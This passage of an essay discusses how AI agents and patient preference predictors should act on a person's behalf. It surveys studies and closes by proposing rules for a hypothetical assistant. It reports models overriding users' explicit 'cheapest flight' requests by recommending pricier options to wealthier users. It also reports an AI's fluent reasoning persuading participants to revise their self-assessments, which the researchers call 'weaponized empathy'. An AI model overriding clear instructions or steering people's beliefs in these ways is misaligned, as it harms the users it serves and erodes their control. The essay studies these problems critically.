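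Sharadin argues in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that predicting a person's text is not the same as predicting her choices. Nobody expects a climate model to predict whether a patient wants to be resuscitated, however much data it has. Language models also change their answers in response to irrelevant details, such as how politely someone words the question, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work.

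The experiment with two-hour interviews partly supports him, because the interviews helped a language model predict people's survey answers but not their choices with real money.

Both sides of the dispute cite that experiment, and both make its result sound better than it was. In the current version of the study, the model gave the person's actual answer 69 percent of the time. This is close to the 68 percent for surrogates, although the questions were too different for a proper comparison. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of about 85 percent would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but that figure is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

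Sharadin also raises the moral worry that software built only to predict accurately can succeed by making people more predictable. This seems to matter little for a patient who is already unconscious, whose earlier preferences can no longer change, but Ana's agent will be making choices for her for years. If it keeps accepting Saturdays because it predicts she will want them, she may get used to them and come to want them.

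### Predict or retrieve

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a different objection to the personalized predictor, or P4. If the patient's files contain statements that bear on the decision, people can read them, so the model is unnecessary. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model relies on what it learned from other people's writing, which is the strategy the proposal was meant to replace. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if a prediction made this way were correct, it would not be based on the patient's own values. The family might not notice, because the model could phrase its guess in the patient's style.

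Marchegiani imagines a woman called Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be paralyzed if she survives. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and her files contain many statements agreeing with this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all these statements would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often. It would also lose information about when Alice said something, to whom, and whether she was joking.

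Marchegiani would instead have software search for relevant statements and show them word for word. The software would divide Alice's files into passages and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It would do the same with two sentences, one saying that she wants to stay alive in her condition and one saying that she doesn't. It would then list under each sentence the passages closest to it in meaning, each with its date, context and a link to the original. Her family and doctors would then weigh the passages.

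This is much better for a case like Alice's, because her relatives can see that the doubts are recent and that she confided them to a friend. But the software still has to interpret what it finds. In Marchegiani's sample output, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, though many people who want every chance of survival also register as donors. The family can at least see this mistake, which they couldn't have done with a fine-tuned model.

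The dilemma also leaves out the common case where no single statement settles the matter but several together suggest an answer. In the interview experiment, people gave grounds for inferring an answer much more often than they stated it outright. Software that only retrieved statements would leave tired relatives to make most of those inferences themselves. Marchegiani accepts that a predictor might be more accurate, but argues that researchers should test it against a retriever as well as against surrogates, and that it would have to be clearly more accurate to make up for being harder to check.

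Several of Earp and colleagues' replies to their other critics bear on this dilemma. They want to build and test a model, because how far it falls back on other people's views depends on how developers fine-tune it. They admit that people curate their social media posts, but point out that people filling in advance directives may also try to sound more devout or devoted to their families than they are. Developers could use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. Earp and colleagues also see the model as one source among several, to help surrogates rather than replace them.

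Earp and colleagues concede that the model shouldn't always predict what a patient would have chosen. If she would have refused an intravenous drug because of a morbid fear of needles, they want the model to identify treatment that fits her deeper values instead. This aim seems humane, but the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a high score wouldn't show that the model had identified anyone's deeper values. Someone also has to decide which of a patient's choices to set aside, and people tend to favor their own values when they do this.

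The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that supports its answer by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke. Nobody can tell whether the email exists unless the software links to it, but with that link, the software does much of what Marchegiani wants.

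It would be sensible for software that predicts a patient's wishes to show any relevant statements from the patient first, and then its prediction, labeled as a guess. Critics and supporters of such software have also suggested letting it draft an advance directive while the patient is well, so that she can correct it herself.

### Letting the principal correct the model

Yun and colleagues had their 20 participants check an AI's picture of them. After they had chatted with the bot for a month, an AI answered five questions on each participant's behalf. Two questions were about wealth and community, and participants had written the other three, such as what love means to them. Participants rated four answers to each question from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the AI had produced them.

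| What the AI based its answer on | Average rating, converted to a percentage |
|---|---|
| The month of chats | 77% |
| The participant's values questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 35% |

A rating of 1 converts to 0 percent and a rating of 6 to 100 percent, so the top figure of 77 percent is a converted rating, not the share of answers that were right. Answers based on the chats scored only about 0.2 points higher on the six-point scale than answers based on the questionnaire. Tone may explain that difference, because participants were judging how an answer sounded as well as the position it took. On the question about wealth, the questionnaire-based answers scored slightly higher. Nineteen numbers from a survey were apparently almost as useful as a month of conversation, and even random values produced answers that people found halfway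 acceptable.

The researchers also had the AI use each participant's chats to fill in the questionnaire for them. Five of the 20 thought the AI's chart of their values represented them better than their own answers did. One of them realized she had misread some questions. Another said Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle, and that she would be more opinionated if she took it again.

The AI sometimes misjudged how much people valued something because they hadn't mentioned it. It gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about nature, which he hadn't talked about, while he had given himself 6. People often don't mention what they take for granted, so they should check any model of their values.

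But reading the AI's assessment can change the subject's mind. Another participant had rated himself 5 on caring about his country's security and stability. The AI gave him 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it, though its only evidence was that the topic had never come up. He read the explanation and said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, report that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot because the AI's reasoning was so persuasive. They warn that a system could use its apparent understanding of people to talk them into things, which they call "weaponized empathy."

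The woman who had misread the questions could check them again, so she had a good reason to change her answer. The man had only a fluent explanation. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they hadn't made, so his agreement is weak evidence that the AI was right.

Ana's agent can reduce this risk by asking before it tells her what it thinks. If it opens with "You seem to value your career more than your family," she may agree only because it suggested the idea. It would do better to ask what she wants to do about Saturdays, then show her the nine decisions and her messages without a verdict. If she changes her mind after reading its explanation, it can ask again a week later, when the explanation is less fresh in her mind. These steps don't remove the agent's influence entirely, but if it never asks, it will keep making mistakes that she could have corrected in a minute.

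### When an agent thinks it knows better than the request

An agent can also reinterpret a principal's clear instruction. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (September 2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues tested 13 language models as personal assistants. They invented 32 users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood, and had rich and poor users send the same requests. Each model could look up a user's profile or read the user's email, and then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programs.

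Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every area where the researchers had reliable results. With Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the difference was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. A rich traveler who hasn't mentioned price may well prefer a better seat, so these recommendations aren't necessarily against anyone's interests.

Recommending more expensive flights to richer users is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, although the list included one at $91. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, the gap was about $20. The models' answers rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest flight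 suitable for someone with that much money.

A price limit in dollars worked better than words, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the financial part of the profile also removed most of the gap, but hiding other parts did not and could widen it. Hiding users' jobs from GPT-5.5 raised its gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model then relied more on the remaining financial information.

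The users were invented and either clearly rich or clearly poor, and each exchange was a single request, so the gaps may be different for real people. But the models had plenty of accurate information about their users, and some used it to override what the users asked for.

### A rule for Ana's agent

The legal sources and the experiments support a rule with three parts:

1. An instruction that Ana gives her agent binds it.
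2. Her behavioral traces fill in the details that the instruction leaves open.
3. If her words and her record conflict on something costly or hard to undo, the agent asks her before acting.

The first part follows the law of agency and the argument from autonomy. It covers only what Ana tells the agent to do, so her essay remains evidence rather than an instruction. The second part resembles the law's treatment of incidental acts. The third part is needed because the agent can't yet tell which explanation of the conflict is right, and a wrong guess could make Ana miss a promotion or a recital. If a wrong guess would do little harm and be easy to undo, as when buying her either the novel she says she wants to read or the business magazine she usually reads, the agent can guess and tell her afterwards.

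Suppose Ana asks for the cheapest flight to Boston, and her records show that she likes window seats and usually pays for extra legroom. The agent should book the cheapest flight and choose a window seat if there's no extra charge. If that flight leaves at five in the morning and one at eight costs $6 more, the agent can tell her so, but it shouldn't choose the later flight for her. She could avoid the early departure by asking for the cheapest flight that leaves after seven.

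Instructions can also conflict. Suppose Ana tells her agent in January to decline all Saturday work, then in March, while on the phone with a client, tells it to accept a Saturday job. The agent should normally follow the later instruction, because sticking to the first would mean deciding for her which one counts. But if she had also said in January that any exception must wait a day, the agent should wait, because she gave that instruction for situations like this.

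The third part is the easiest to abuse. An agent can avoid asking by deciding that a conflict is minor, and if it asks about everything, Ana will soon approve its requests without reading them. She should therefore decide for herself when it must ask, perhaps whenever $200 or a promise to another person is at stake. The agent would always bring her an offer of a job abroad, however well it had predicted her earlier choices.

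The rule doesn't determine what the agent should do about this Saturday, because Ana has given no instruction and can't be reached. The agent can't use her traces to decide whether she should go, because that is the whole question rather than a detail. The agent should start by asking the client whether Ana can confirm tomorrow or join by video.

If the client insists on an answer tonight, accepting provisionally looks attractive, since Ana can cancel in the morning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that she would rather stay home. An unwanted trip would harm her by 10 units, missing a meeting she wanted would also harm her by 10, and canceling would harm her by 2.

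| What happens | Cost if she would rather stay home | Cost if she would rather go | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent declines | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Agent accepts, and she always cancels unwanted trips | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Agent accepts, and she cancels one unwanted trip in four | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |

If Ana would readily cancel a trip she didn't want, accepting is better, even though she would probably rather stay home. But she may find it hard to say no, and canceling on a client is harder than declining, so she might go on trips she doesn't want. With these numbers, accepting is worse than declining if she would cancel fewer than about 42 percent of the trips she didn't want.

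So if the client won't wait, the agent should say that Ana can't commit to Saturday. Without an agent, the client would have heard nothing tonight, so a polite message leaves Ana no worse off, whereas an acceptance makes a promise she never authorized. Someone who understands substituted judgment as pure prediction will disagree, because Ana has said yes eight times out of nine. That is a serious objection, and the answer would change if the agent knew that she would lose the promotion by refusing. In the morning, the agent should tell Ana what it did and why, and ask how to handle future Saturdays.

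### Consent to reading private logs

All of this assumes that the agent is allowed to read Ana's calendar, her essay and her messages. The essay is public, but she never meant anyone else to read the message to her sister, and a log of her searches could reveal an illness or a plan to leave her job.

Earp and colleagues think people should ideally give permission in advance and choose which kinds of data a model may use. If a patient hasn't done so, a surrogate might consent for her, or the model might use only public material. They add that a model running on a local computer needn't send anything to a company. Surrogate consent has a weakness, though, because the relative who gives it may be the person the patient was hiding something from.

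Retrieving a patient's statements is especially intrusive, as Marchegiani acknowledges. A search for her views on life support could show her family that she doubted their religion, or turn up evidence of an affair. A trained model might only hint at such things, but retrieval shows the messages themselves, including what other people wrote. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. This would protect the patient's secrets from her family, but the friend she confided in still wouldn't have agreed to let a stranger read their conversation.

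A person who lets an agent read a source may still object to some uses of it. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study often wanted an accurate profile for their own use but would have shown an employer or a relative only parts of it, and 17 of the 20 worried about companies building such profiles. Ana might let her agent read her email to arrange meetings without expecting a message about her pension to affect which flights it shows her. Blocking one kind of information may not prevent this, since the agent can infer it from other kinds. Her permission should therefore specify purposes as well as sources, and the agent should be able to show her which records it used for a decision.

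Ana could reasonably let her agent consider the message to her sister when deciding about this Saturday. That permission wouldn't cover quoting the message to the client as the reason she can't come.
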